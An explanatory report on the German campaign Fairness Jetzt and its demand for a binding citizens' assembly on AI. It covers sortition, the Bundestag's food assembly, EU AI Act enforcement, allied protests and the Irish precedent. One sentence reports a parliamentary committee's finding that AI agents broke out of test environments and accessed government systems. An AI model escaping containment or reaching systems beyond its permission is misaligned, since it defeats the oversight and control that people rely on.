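# Fairness Jetzt and the demand for a citizens' assembly on AI in Germany

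## How citizens' assemblies work and who makes AI rules in Germany

A citizens' assembly (*Bürgerrat* in German) is a group of people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and write recommendations. Choosing people by lot is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust the lot so that the group mirrors the population in age, sex, education and region. Germany has used such groups since the 1970s. In January 2026 a protest campaign called Fairness Jetzt ("Fairness Now") began to demand one on artificial intelligence. Unusually, it demanded that politicians be required to carry out the assembly's recommendations.

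German citizens' assemblies are usually advisory, so the parliament, government or town council that receives their recommendations may accept, change or ignore them. If an assembly were binding, the state would have a legal duty to carry out its recommendations. *Bürgerräte als eine zeitgemässe Ergänzung der repräsentativen Demokratie* (Lietzmann, Renn and colleagues, 2021), a guide to setting up assemblies in Germany, treats them as advisory, with citizens helping to prepare a decision that parliament then makes. According to Mehr Demokratie's *2025 review* (2026), three municipalities in a climate project use a mixed form. An assembly drafts proposals for local climate policy, and residents then vote on them in a binding referendum.

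### From the commission to the handover

In 2023 and 2024, the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of the federal parliament, ran a citizens' assembly on food policy. It was the first that the Bundestag had set up itself, and it is the best documented German case. This account draws mainly on the assembly's final report, the Bundestag's *Bürgergutachten* (2024).

Parliaments, ministries, state governments, town councils and private associations have all commissioned citizens' assemblies. On 10 May 2023 the Bundestag voted to set one up with 160 participants. The same decision fixed the topic, the traits in which participants had to mirror the population, and guiding questions, such as where the state should act on food and where it should stay out. Whoever commissions an assembly therefore shapes much of it before participants are chosen by lot.

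The draw came next, in two stages. The organisers first picked 84 municipalities at random, making sure that every federal state and every size of town had its share. Larger places were more likely to be picked, and the number of letters per place made up for that. In Bavaria, for example, Weißenburg (18,593 inhabitants) was about ten times as likely to be picked as Patersdorf (1,764). Both were picked and both received 238 letters, so a Patersdorf resident was then about ten times as likely to get one as a Weißenburg resident. The two effects cancel out, so everyone in the country aged 16 or over starts with the same chance of an invitation. The Bundestag's *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023), a technical account of the draw, also explains that officials announced the time of the municipal draw two hours ahead and took the random numbers from a public generator, so that nobody could secretly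 repeat the draw until they got a result they preferred.

The population registers of the chosen municipalities then supplied names and addresses, and 19,327 people received a letter. Of these, 2,220, or about 11 percent, replied that they would like to take part. In earlier comparable draws, between 2 and 8 percent had done so.

### Adjusting the lot: an example

If the only aim had been to fill 160 seats, a few thousand letters would have done. The Bundestag sent so many because it expected the wrong mix of people to answer, and it was right. The imbalance was largest in education:

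| Highest qualification | Replies | Places expected from an unadjusted draw | Places in the assembly | Chance of a place after replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (no vocational qualification and no university entrance) | 70 | 5 | 33 | 47% |
| Middle (vocational training or university entrance) | 562 | 41 | 85 | 15% |
| High (degree, master craftsman's certificate or similar) | 1,588 | 114 | 42 | 3% |
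| Total | 2,220 | 160 | 160 | 7% |

A purely random draw from the people who replied would have produced an assembly in which seven in ten members had a higher qualification, compared with roughly a quarter of the population. To avoid this, a computer program created 1,000 line-ups of 160 people, numbered 000 to 999, each of which matched the population in state, size of municipality, age, sex and education. On 21 July 2023 Bärbel Bas, then president of the Bundestag, publicly drew number 187, and the people in that line-up became the members. People from groups with few volunteers appeared in more of the line-ups, which raised their chances of selection. A volunteer with few qualifications was about 18 times as likely to be selected as one with a degree.

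The method corrects the group's proportions, but it cannot make the 70 volunteers in the first row typical of the people they represent. If the letters reached each educational group in proportion to its size, fewer than 2 percent of the least educated said yes, compared with about 31 percent of the most educated. People who accept such an invitation probably differ from their neighbours in confidence, free time or trust in politics. Dean, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Citizen Deliberation in Germany* that selection bias remains a risk as long as people can decline. After studying an earlier national assembly on democracy, they concluded that organisers should also balance the group by attitudes if they want to include people who have turned away from politics.

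Specialists disagree about whether to use selection criteria connected with the topic. Lietzmann and colleagues advise against them because they could distort the result. The Bundestag used one for its assembly on food. It expected vegetarians and vegans to volunteer in large numbers, so it limited them to their share of the population, which gave them 20 of the 160 places. An assembly on AI would face the same choice, since people who already fear or admire the technology are presumably the most likely to answer the invitation.

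### Evidence, discussion and voting

The food assembly met on three weekends in Berlin and six evenings online between September 2023 and January 2024. Most members knew little about food law or farming at the start, so the choice of speakers mattered a lot. The parties' groups in the Bundestag named eleven academics to a scientific advisory board, which helped to choose the speakers and had to ensure they represented a range of views. Members of the board later wrote, in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme von Mitgliedern des wissenschaftlichen Beirates zum Ergebnis des Bürgerrates*, that to their knowledge the parties had neither influenced nor contacted the academics. This is the board's own account, but the cross-party nomination was also a safeguard. The citizens could propose experts too, and could call fact-checkers to their tables when they disagreed about facts.

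Participants mostly talked in groups of seven or eight. At each table, a professional moderator kept the discussion on topic and on time and made sure everyone spoke, while an assistant noted the results on a digital pinboard. Moderation matters because, according to evidence cited by Dean and colleagues, women and less educated people can be at a disadvantage in such discussions even when they have their fair share of the seats. For most of the process, the organisers reshuffled the groups at random to keep people from settling into fixed roles. After each round, everyone met in plenary to hear about the other groups' progress. Participants also visited places such as a dairy farm and a food bank, and had to buy dinner for a family of four with nine euros at a supermarket.

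The members could send the Bundestag no more than nine prioritised recommendations, so they then had to narrow down their topics. An editing group of citizens and moderators condensed over 70 suggested topics into seven fields. Each member had three stickers to distribute among these, and the top three fields went forward. Education got few stickers because members had heard that it is a matter for the federal states and that recommendations on it to the Bundestag would lead nowhere. Some members were angry, and a number of people complained afterwards that a subject close to their hearts had dropped out. They later brought it back as a general recommendation outside the ranking. This is relevant to AI because much of the power to decide on AI also lies outside the Bundestag.

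Small groups drafted the recommendations. The advisory board commented on terminology, legal responsibilities and examples from elsewhere, but not on how to vote. Some groups accepted the comments and others rejected them. The organisers did not force a compromise when a group could not agree, so supporters and opponents of a sugar tax, who were about equal in number, wrote separate drafts.

In the final vote, members could vote yes, no or abstain, and a recommendation passed if more than half of those entitled to vote said yes. Members then rated the importance of each successful recommendation from one to six, and the average scores determined the ranking. Free lunches for all children came first, with 99 of 113 votes in favour. A levy to pay for better animal welfare had the narrowest majority of the nine recommendations, with 80 votes, equal to half the assembly's original membership.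 Only 113 people voted because 18 had left earlier, and illness and a rail strike kept others at home on the last weekend.

The assembly handed its report to the Bundestag on 20 February 2024, and the Bundestag began debating it the same day. The citizens had no formal role after that.

### How common assemblies are

In the 1970s Peter Dienel, a German professor, devised an early form of the procedure called the "planning cell", in which about 25 randomly chosen people worked on a question, usually a local one. Since then Germany has held more than 400 assemblies of various kinds with members chosen by lot. The University of Wuppertal and Mehr Demokratie ("More Democracy"), an association that campaigns for assemblies and helps to run some of them, count them each year. *Bürgerräte 2025* (Wieczorek, 2025) lists 58 for 2025, of which 52 had finished and 6 were still running. The highest annual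 figure so far was 76, in 2022.

Of the 49 citizens' assemblies that started in 2025, 41 were municipal, seven were at state level and one was national; the rest of the 58 had started earlier. All 16 states have now held at least one. The national assembly, on taxes and public finances, had the support of a taxpayers' association, a tax justice network and Mehr Demokratie, but no federal body commissioned it. The current federal government's coalition agreement provides for further assemblies, but Wieczorek saw no new Bundestag assembly coming, and the Bundestag has closed the administrative unit that organised its first one.

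The total includes many formats much smaller than the assembly on food, because Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Assembly Report* uses "citizens' assembly" as an umbrella term. In the Saxon town of Moritzburg, for example, 19 primary school pupils drawn by lot built models of the sports grounds they wanted. About 3,280 people took part in assemblies across the country in 2025, an average of fewer than 60 per assembly. A local assembly can cost as little as a few tens of thousands of euros. Germany therefore has plenty of experience with choosing participants by lot, but very little of it comes from national assemblies with an official commission, which is the scale that a decision on AI policy would seem to call for.

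### Who makes the rules on AI

Most AI law in Germany comes from the European Union. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national parliaments having to turn it into domestic law. The European Commission proposes such laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopt them. German voters therefore influence the AI Act through the members they elect to the European Parliament and through the federal government's vote in the Council.

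The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. Its rules are risk-based, so they get stricter as the possible harm grows. The Act bans a small number of uses. The next tier, "high-risk" systems, is legal but carries heavy duties. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, gives as examples AI that screens job applicants, scores creditworthiness or works inside medical devices. Companies that supply such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and pass a conformity assessment.

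Most of the high-risk duties have not started yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. It moved the start of the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date went from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the 

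*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise those companies. The amendment also softened a duty that affects many workplaces. Employers that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

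The Omnibus also amended the Act to ban AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video have had to meet the Act's transparency rules for synthetic content since the same date.

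Germany's role so far has largely been to decide who enforces these rules. The responsible ministry is the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger. He presented the government's implementing bill to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 and called it a first step (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). In the bill, the government said that implementation was mandatory and that there was no alternative, although it had compared several ways to implement the rules. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026, according to the version sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states (Bundesrat, 2026, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*).

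The final law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecommunications networks, the main supervisor of AI. The financial regulator BaFin covers banks and insurers, and the states supervise AI in their own public bodies. For sensitive areas such as policing, border control and the courts, the law creates an independent three-person chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year. A coordination centre at the same agency must regularly involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states. That list does not include citizens chosen by lot, so an assembly on AI would need a separate decision by the Bundestag or the government, or a private sponsor.

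## What Fairness Jetzt has done since January 2026

Fairness Jetzt has put its demand to the federal government through a petition and a series of protests in Berlin. The protests seem to have drawn little press coverage, so the record is incomplete. Much of it comes from Aktion Freiheit statt Angst (roughly "Action for Freedom Instead of Fear"), a civil-liberties group that opposes mass surveillance. Its members took part in some of the protests and sympathise with the campaign.

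### January to June

The campaign held its first action outside the Chancellery in January 2026. The press does not seem to have covered it, and it is unclear how many people came or who spoke.

In February, fewer than two dozen people rallied at the same place to demand stronger regulation of AI, according to *Chattie, wie zündet man ein Rechenzentrum an?* (Klute, 2026), a report on Germany's anti-AI movement for the newspaper taz. The place and the demand fit Fairness Jetzt, but it is not known whether the campaign organised the rally. Ana-Maria Ioanid, a 38-year-old programmer giving the first speech of her life, warned there that people could lose their jobs because AI was replacing everything.

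Two weeks later her employer gave her notice. The company closed her site in March, and managers told the staff that AI would do the work in future, according to *Sie verlor ihren Job an die KI* (Neumann, 2026), the page for a taz podcast about the case. The company may have had other reasons for closing the site, but a campaign about AI and work would understandably find a story like this useful.

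Aktion Freiheit statt Angst also joined a protest outside the economics ministry on 19 February, but that one was about energy. The campaigning organisation Campact had turned the square into a "scrap yard for renewables" to oppose the minister's plans for gas-fired power plants (Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, *Wirtschaftsministerin gefährdet Wirtschaft*, 2026).

The best-documented Fairness Jetzt event is the rally outside the Chancellery on Sunday 7 June under the slogan "Your Work – Your Future – Your Decision!". It was the fourth event of the year, according to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Fair and safe AI in Germany*, so at least two of the three earlier ones seem to have gone unreported. The group gave no attendance figure for the rally.

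Many of the people at the rally worked in the arts and media, including actors, voice actors and media technicians. One voice actress said she was under pressure to let Netflix train AI on her voice. Participants called for stronger workers' rights and a fair transition to AI. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst wrote that AI could soon affect up to 60 percent of all jobs. It gave no source for the figure, and a job can be affected without being eliminated. The group also wrote that assembly-line workers in poorer countries have to wear cameras on their foreheads to record their hand movements as training data, but it named no company or country.

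The organisers got people in the crowd talking to one another and then shared the results from the stage. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst thought this format made the rally more engaging. The format has something in common with a citizens' assembly, but the people in the crowd had chosen to come, and many had a direct stake in the subject.

The civil-liberties group also concluded that the discussions supported expropriating big technology companies, a demand it attributed to the US senator Bernie Sanders. It added that all of humanity should have a say in where, how and when to use AI, and that some areas, such as automatic weapons, should be off limits. The campaign's demand, as the group reproduced it, includes neither expropriation nor a list of forbidden uses.

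### The autumn protests

The next event with a known date took place on 31 October, judging by the photographs in *Fairness jetzt!* (2026), which Aktion Freiheit statt Angst published the following day under the heading "For fair and safe AI". The group's calendar lists an event called "Nicht ohne uns!" ("Not without us!") on that date and another with the same name on 30 November, when Fairness Jetzt protested again, so the campaign probably used that name for both days.

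The themes may have widened by autumn. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst filed its June report under keywords such as jobs, professions and co-determination. For the autumn events it kept these and added billionaires, wars, errors, hallucination (the tendency of AI systems to make things up) and catastrophe. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst chose the keywords itself, so they are only a hint of what speakers talked about.

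On 30 November, the campaign protested at the digital ministry in Friedrichstraße. The demonstrators called for a conversation about how AI could be regulated and received no positive response, according to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Digitalminister aufwecken* ("Waking up the digital minister", 2026). It is unclear whether the minister, Karsten Wildberger, was in the building or heard about the request. Including this protest, the campaign had held at least six events that year.

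### The demand and the people behind it

Fairness Jetzt wants a "legally binding citizens' assembly" on AI. Randomly selected citizens would deliberate on the use of AI and develop "legally binding recommendations for policymakers", as Aktion Freiheit statt Angst quoted the demand in June. The campaign argues that AI profoundly affects social life and therefore needs a democratic response. It also tells the chancellor that citizens' assemblies are a proven way to deal with difficult issues. However, Germany's experience is almost entirely with advisory assemblies. Good results from those are some evidence that citizens can handle a hard subject, but weaker evidence of what happens when politicians must follow the recommendations.

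This wording leaves most of the design open, including the number of members, the questions they would answer and how to choose experts. "The use of AI" could cover software that screens job applicants, chatbots in schools or weapons. Even the food assembly, with its much narrower subject, had to drop topics. The campaign would also need to settle who writes the assembly's brief. If the government wrote it, the government could keep the most contentious questions off the agenda, and a legal duty to carry out the recommendations would matter less.

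The campaign's petition is addressed to the federal government, and people can sign it on the campaign's website. The government could commission an advisory assembly, but making an assembly's results legally binding would require at least a law, so the Bundestag would also have to agree.

Fairness Jetzt's claim on its website to be the first movement for democratic AI regulation is doubtful. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 that wants a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, also demands democratic control. In Britain, the group Pull the Plug began calling for binding citizens' assemblies on AI before Fairness Jetzt's first action. Fairness Jetzt may still have been the first to build a German campaign around the idea.

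Fairness Jetzt's organisers are harder to identify. *Mitmachen* (2026), the campaign's recruitment page, names no founder or funder and gives no membership figure. The June report by Aktion Freiheit statt Angst does not identify the organisers either. The recruitment page, first published on 3 April, invites people to join WhatsApp and Signal groups, subscribe to a newsletter and follow the campaign on social media. It also asks for donations, but does not show how much of the campaign's money comes from them. Without figures for members, signatures or income, there is no good way to judge how much support the campaign has.

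### How the government has responded

The federal government does not seem to have commented publicly on the demand for a binding assembly. The unsuccessful request at the digital ministry is the only recorded direct contact with the government.

Members of the government have nevertheless talked about public involvement in AI. Four weeks before the protest at his ministry, Wildberger said he wanted to take people along in making Germany an "AI country" by 2030, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026). At the government's Digital Summit in early November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called AI a matter of social policy and spoke of putting people at the centre. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights organisation, welcomed the language but doubted that policy matched it. Its *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) said that civil society and critical voices were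 scarcely represented at the summit and that the government's digital policy consisted mainly of industrial policy.

These statements do not commit the government to an assembly. To "take people along" normally means to win their support for a direction someone else has chosen. Fairness Jetzt wants citizens to choose the direction, so Wildberger could keep his promise with a good information campaign and still reject the demand.

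The government has gone further on international control of powerful AI. Merz co-signed a declaration on the subject at the United Nations in September. Wildberger has proposed an international supervisory authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. German president Frank-Walter Steinmeier raised the question of limits on AI in a speech at Peking University on 29 October. PauseAI Deutschland's *PauseAI fordert am Brandenburger Tor ein internationales KI-Abkommen* (2026) lists these steps and urges the government to follow them with action. All three steps involve only governments and diplomats, so they bring Fairness Jetzt's goal no closer, but they suggest that ministers take some of the underlying worries seriously.

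### Other AI protests in Germany

PauseAI's German branch held a rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day after Fairness Jetzt's October event and the day before the Digital Summit. By its own count, about 90 people came. The branch wants Germany to work with other EU countries and partners such as Britain towards an international agreement to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until safety and democratic control can be guaranteed. It says its target is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that it does not want to abolish today's AI.

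Ben Schmidt, the branch's co-leader, told the crowd, "We are not against technology", and said the group wanted a future in which humanity was still in control. Another speaker was Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988 and publishes novels about runaway AI under the name Karl Olsberg. Wendt criticized human stupidity, above all the race to build an AI that its makers can no longer control.

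PauseAI also has more contacts in politics and academia than Fairness Jetzt is known to have. It has 15 local groups, is listed in the Bundestag's lobby register, and has been in touch with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January. Before the AI summit in New Delhi in February, 153 professors signed its appeal for an AI safety agreement, including the mathematician and Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze. These figures come from PauseAI, and contact with an office does not mean that the member of parliament agrees with the group. PauseAI notes that the Bundestag has no counterpart to the cross-party bill to ban superintelligence that British MPs introduced in September.

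WeMove Europe, which organises petitions across the EU, likewise calls for a halt until there is proof of safety. Other protesters are more concerned with the buildings and raw materials that AI needs. Neumann reports protests in German villages and in countries of the global South where companies mine materials for the AI boom. The scale of the construction helps explain the interest. Klute notes that one data centre being built in Lübbenau, Brandenburg, is due to run 100,000 AI chips. A conference called "Cables of Resistance" drew 750 people, many more than any of the German rallies with a known attendance.

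Opponents of data centres generally want construction to stop, and a version of this demand has reached party politics. In November Felix Schachenmayr, a Green party member in Berlin, drafted an amendment to a motion on AI for the party's national conference. The motion rejected fossil power generation on the sites of new data centres. *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03* went further and proposed halting all expansion of data centres that rely on gas or other fossil energy, wherever the power is generated. New centres could draw no more than 25 megawatts, and operators would have to use 60 percent of their waste heat, instead of the 20 percent the law requires from 2028. A day after Schachenmayr created the draft, it had 18 of the 91 co-sponsors it needed, so it is evidence only of interest among some members.

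### The London march

The foreign protest closest to Fairness Jetzt took place in London on 28 February. Demonstrators marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google around King's Cross, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's report from the march, *Scream if you want to move slower!* Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day. The march was the largest AI protest Britain had seen, though very small for a London demonstration. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

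Of the two organisers, PauseAI called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, while Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Global Action Plan, an environmental group coordinating demonstrations against data centres across the country that weekend, also supported the march.

The marchers were at least as varied. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators came because they believed AI companies were taking their work and using it to replace them. Many people mentioned data centres and water. A musician suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe, but the pace of progress alarmed him and he worried about human extinction.

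Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd "We do not agree on everything", but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, argued that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and possible future disasters. Transformer saw the mix as both an opportunity and a problem for the organisers, who would have to hold it together. It also noted that earlier movements had often demanded assemblies, for example on climate, but had rarely got far.

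The day ended with what the organisers called an "assembly", in which participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Respectful disagreement was welcome. But the participants had not been drawn by lot and had just marched against AI companies, so their conclusions are a poor guide to what the wider population would decide.

### Where an assembly fits with the other demands

Fairness Jetzt wants a citizens' assembly, whereas PauseAI, WeMove Europe and the opponents of data centres each want a particular decision. Anyone who expects to persuade ordinary citizens can support an assembly. It probably appeals to a mixed movement because an illustrator, a trade unionist and someone worried about extinction can all back it without first agreeing on what should happen to AI, though their disagreements would return once the assembly began to vote.

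A citizens' assembly would partly suit PauseAI's goals. PauseAI mainly asks the German government to start negotiations, and a German assembly could recommend that. The recommendation might carry weight because it would come from people with no prior commitment to the cause. An assembly could also help define the "democratic control" that PauseAI wants in place before development resumes. It could not bring about the pause itself, because the companies and governments that matter most are outside Germany.

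But the assembly might reject a pause, because its members could conclude that it would be impossible to enforce or that Germany would lose more from slower medical research than it would gain in safety. If the assembly were only advisory, PauseAI could go back to its Bundestag offices and argue that the assembly had got it wrong. A binding recommendation against a pause would close off that route, at least for a time. Making the recommendations binding therefore gives Fairness Jetzt's proposal its power, but also makes it a gamble for anyone who believes a pause is urgent and necessary.

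Fairness Jetzt wants citizens to deliberate on the *use* of AI, while PauseAI worries about its *development*. An assembly could produce strict rules on AI in offices, schools and hospitals without ever discussing whether companies should build more powerful systems. Pull the Plug's version avoids this problem because its assemblies would consider how AI should be developed. Supporters of a pause would therefore have good reason to read the brief closely before endorsing a German assembly.

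Time is another source of tension, since the food assembly took more than nine months from the Bundestag's decision to the final report. Someone who wants a halt now, as WeMove Europe does, might reasonably ask for that first and for an assembly afterwards on the conditions for ending it. This would protect against harm in the meantime, but it would also settle the largest question, whether to halt, before the citizens met. An assembly would be poorly placed to do technical testing, but it could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave specialists to judge whether a given system stays within that limit.

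A dispute over a data centre concerns a specific site and its neighbours, power and water, so a local assembly may suit it better than a national one. A national assembly could still set general conditions, such as limits on size or fossil power. It could also decide that the country needs more data centres, and residents who had campaigned for an assembly would then face a binding recommendation to build one near them.

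Fairness Jetzt's own supporters would have to accept the same uncertainty. Voice actors and media technicians were prominent at the June rally, but they would have few seats, if any, in an assembly of 160 people that mirrored the population. They could give evidence and try to persuade the members, but the members would vote, and some, such as an office worker who saves an hour a day with AI, might see the matter differently.

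## The case for a binding citizens' assembly on AI

Fairness Jetzt has argued for its demand in only a few sentences. Pull the Plug, a British campaign that wants much the same thing, has written more, and academics and democracy groups have made arguments that both campaigns could use. The combined case is that AI is changing everyone's life and a few US companies decide how. Elected politicians could take that decision away from the companies, but they are slow and industry lobbies them. People chosen by lot can decide more freely because they don't have to win re-election or please donors. But politicians can ignore advice they dislike, so the law should require them to carry out the citizens' recommendations.

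### Pull the Plug's version

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug in late 2025, according to Transformer. In its *About Us*, the group asks the British government to pay for binding assemblies, whose members it describes as "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts". It says it will set up an assembly itself if the government would rather listen to industrial lobbyists.

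The comparison with a jury suits the demand because a jury's verdict is more than advice to the court. But a jury applies existing law to one case, while an assembly on AI would help write laws that apply to everyone.

Fairness Jetzt's demand is very close to that of the British campaign Pull the Plug, down to the complaint about US companies, except that Fairness Jetzt wants only one assembly and has not said who should pay for it. There is no stated link between the campaigns. Fairness Jetzt's demand, as published in June, does not mention Pull the Plug, and Pull the Plug's home page, *Let People Control AI*, did not mention Fairness Jetzt in early December 2026. Both may have borrowed from the climate movement, though for Fairness Jetzt this is a guess. Extinction Rebellion has long demanded that governments be led by the decisions of a citizens' assembly, and Lurken is an obvious connection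 between Pull the Plug and the climate movement.

The idea is also older than either campaign. The UK Parliament public petition *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* said the government "must enact all recommendations". It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business. Pull the Plug has since attracted more people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that hundreds joined the march it organised with Extinction Rebellion in London on 5 December 2026.

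After that march, Pull the Plug planned a public meeting on the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. This may be the "AI Sitting" listed on the website of House of the People, a grassroots group. More than 1,000 people applied to the lottery for the group's first assembly, in July 2025, and 85 became members. According to House of the People's *The People's Charter*, a grassroots movement set the programme, aiming to demand change on wealth inequality, genocide and climate breakdown. A campaign can learn a lot from such an assembly, but it would be hard to justify binding a state to the results, because people had to hear about the lottery and apply, and the organisers already knew what kind of change they wanted.

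### Why citizens should decide

Few people would dispute that AI affects everyone. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI affects every aspect of people's lives. It had heard of systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of others that scanned faces in public places without consent. Pull the Plug wrote on an older version of its home page that one in four British teenagers uses chatbots for mental health support.

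Taxes and hospitals also affect everyone, and most countries leave those to parliament. The campaigns have a stronger case with AI because, as the committee noted, people are often unaware that a system is being used in a way that affects them. A job applicant who does not know that software rejected her cannot complain to her member of parliament about it or vote accordingly. Members of an assembly would spend weeks learning how such systems work, so they could object to things that most voters never notice.

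The complaint about US companies concerns power. The paper *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) warns that AI systems and the people who control them may gain unprecedented power, and asks who should wield it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights gave the more everyday example of large developers, who can pass legal liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, although these often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks.

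Still, the EU sets rules for AI sold in Germany, and German employers choose whether to buy it. AI companies have the most freedom in deciding what to build and when to release it, and a German assembly would have the least influence over those decisions. For this reason, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, has proposed a larger assembly. Her *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. A global assembly would match the reach of the technology better, but it would have no government to carry out its decisions.

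Most of the recent evidence that politicians are slow comes from Britain. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. They were concerned that industry lobbying and US pressure were making ministers too cautious. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far the rules should go. The government then missed its 14 November deadline for answering the human rights committee and had still not replied by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

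A House of Commons committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable AI models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. It noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is another example of regulation falling behind the technology.

This evidence points more to delay than to capture by lobbyists, because none of it traces a particular decision to a particular lobbying effort. Many of the complaints also come from members of parliament, so some elected politicians do see the problem. They could not make the government act on their reports, and neither could an advisory assembly. An assembly would also take time, so it might help more where politicians are deadlocked than where they need to act faster.

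The Humanistische Union, a German civil rights association, argues in *Demokratisierung* that a lottery gives everyone a real chance of taking part, because neither party position nor fame makes any difference. Supporters also cite ancient Athens. The Athenians drew most of their officials and judges by lot, partly to prevent abuse of power, according to a presentation published by the Schader-Stiftung (2025), a German foundation. People drawn by lot who will never stand for re-election also don't have to fund a campaign or please a party leader.

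Critics worry that ordinary people know too little about AI. Supporters answer that assembly members would hear from experts first, and that many of the questions are not technical. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it. Engineers can estimate how often hiring software wrongly rejects someone, but they have no special authority on whether quicker hiring is worth those errors.

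Companies and campaigners could still lobby an assembly chosen by lottery, by trying to influence the choice of experts, the briefing papers or the members themselves. Hardly anyone would bother to bribe or threaten a member of an advisory assembly, but the temptation would be much greater if 81 of 160 votes could decide what a large company was allowed to sell. One remedy is to keep the members' names and discussions secret, as with some juries. The Humanistische Union prefers public sittings for its proposed chamber, also drawn by lot, to prevent backroom deals, but these would make the members easier to find and pressure.

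### Why advice might not be enough

An advisory assembly also has members without seats or donors, so the argument for binding force is about what happens after the assembly hands over its proposals. The Humanistische Union calls today's assemblies toothless and says that their members must realise they are only simulating democracy. A government can commission an assembly, praise the citizens for their work, adopt the proposals it already liked and drop the others. It may also gain time by telling critics to wait for the results.

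Making the assembly's decisions binding might also change who takes part. The Humanistische Union says that assemblies have so far mainly interested people with a university education, which fits the replies to the Bundestag's invitations for its food assembly. People who think politicians never listen have little reason to give up several weekends to advise them. More of them might come if the vote were binding, but no German assembly has tested this.

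A binding assembly would be difficult to secure because politicians would have to agree to bind themselves. Klima-Mitbestimmung JETZT ("Climate Co-determination NOW") once petitioned for a national citizens' assembly on climate policy and wanted the Bundestag to commit in advance to how it would treat the proposals. The Bundestag closed the petition by passing it to the parliamentary groups for their information (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023). A demand for fully binding proposals goes further and would probably meet more resistance.

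### Ireland

Supporters most often point to Ireland, where citizens' assemblies came before the votes that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018. The Schader-Stiftung presentation uses both cases as models for Germany. According to the presentation, the assembly provides quality, while a referendum adds large numbers of voters and binding force.

Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given a foetus a right to life equal to the mother's, so abortion was illegal in almost all cases. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly to consider this and four other topics. It had 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the citizens to match the population in age, sex, social class and region. None were politicians, whereas politicians had made up a third of the earlier convention that discussed same-sex marriage. The assembly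 spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and then voted by secret ballot.

A committee of both houses of parliament accepted most of the recommendations. The government then drafted a constitutional amendment, and on 25 May 2018 voters approved it by 66 to 34 percent. Parliament passed the new abortion law that December.

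| Question | Assembly (April 2017) | Parliamentary committee (December 2017) | Result (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen to the constitutional clause? | 87% against keeping it unchanged; 57% for replacing it with a power for parliament to legislate | Delete it | Voters replaced it with a power for parliament to legislate |
| Should abortion be legal without a stated reason? | 64% yes, with opinion divided mainly between limits of 12 and 22 weeks | Yes, up to 12 weeks | Legal up to 12 weeks |
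| Should it be legal for a serious foetal abnormality that is not fatal? | 80% yes | No | Not a legal ground |

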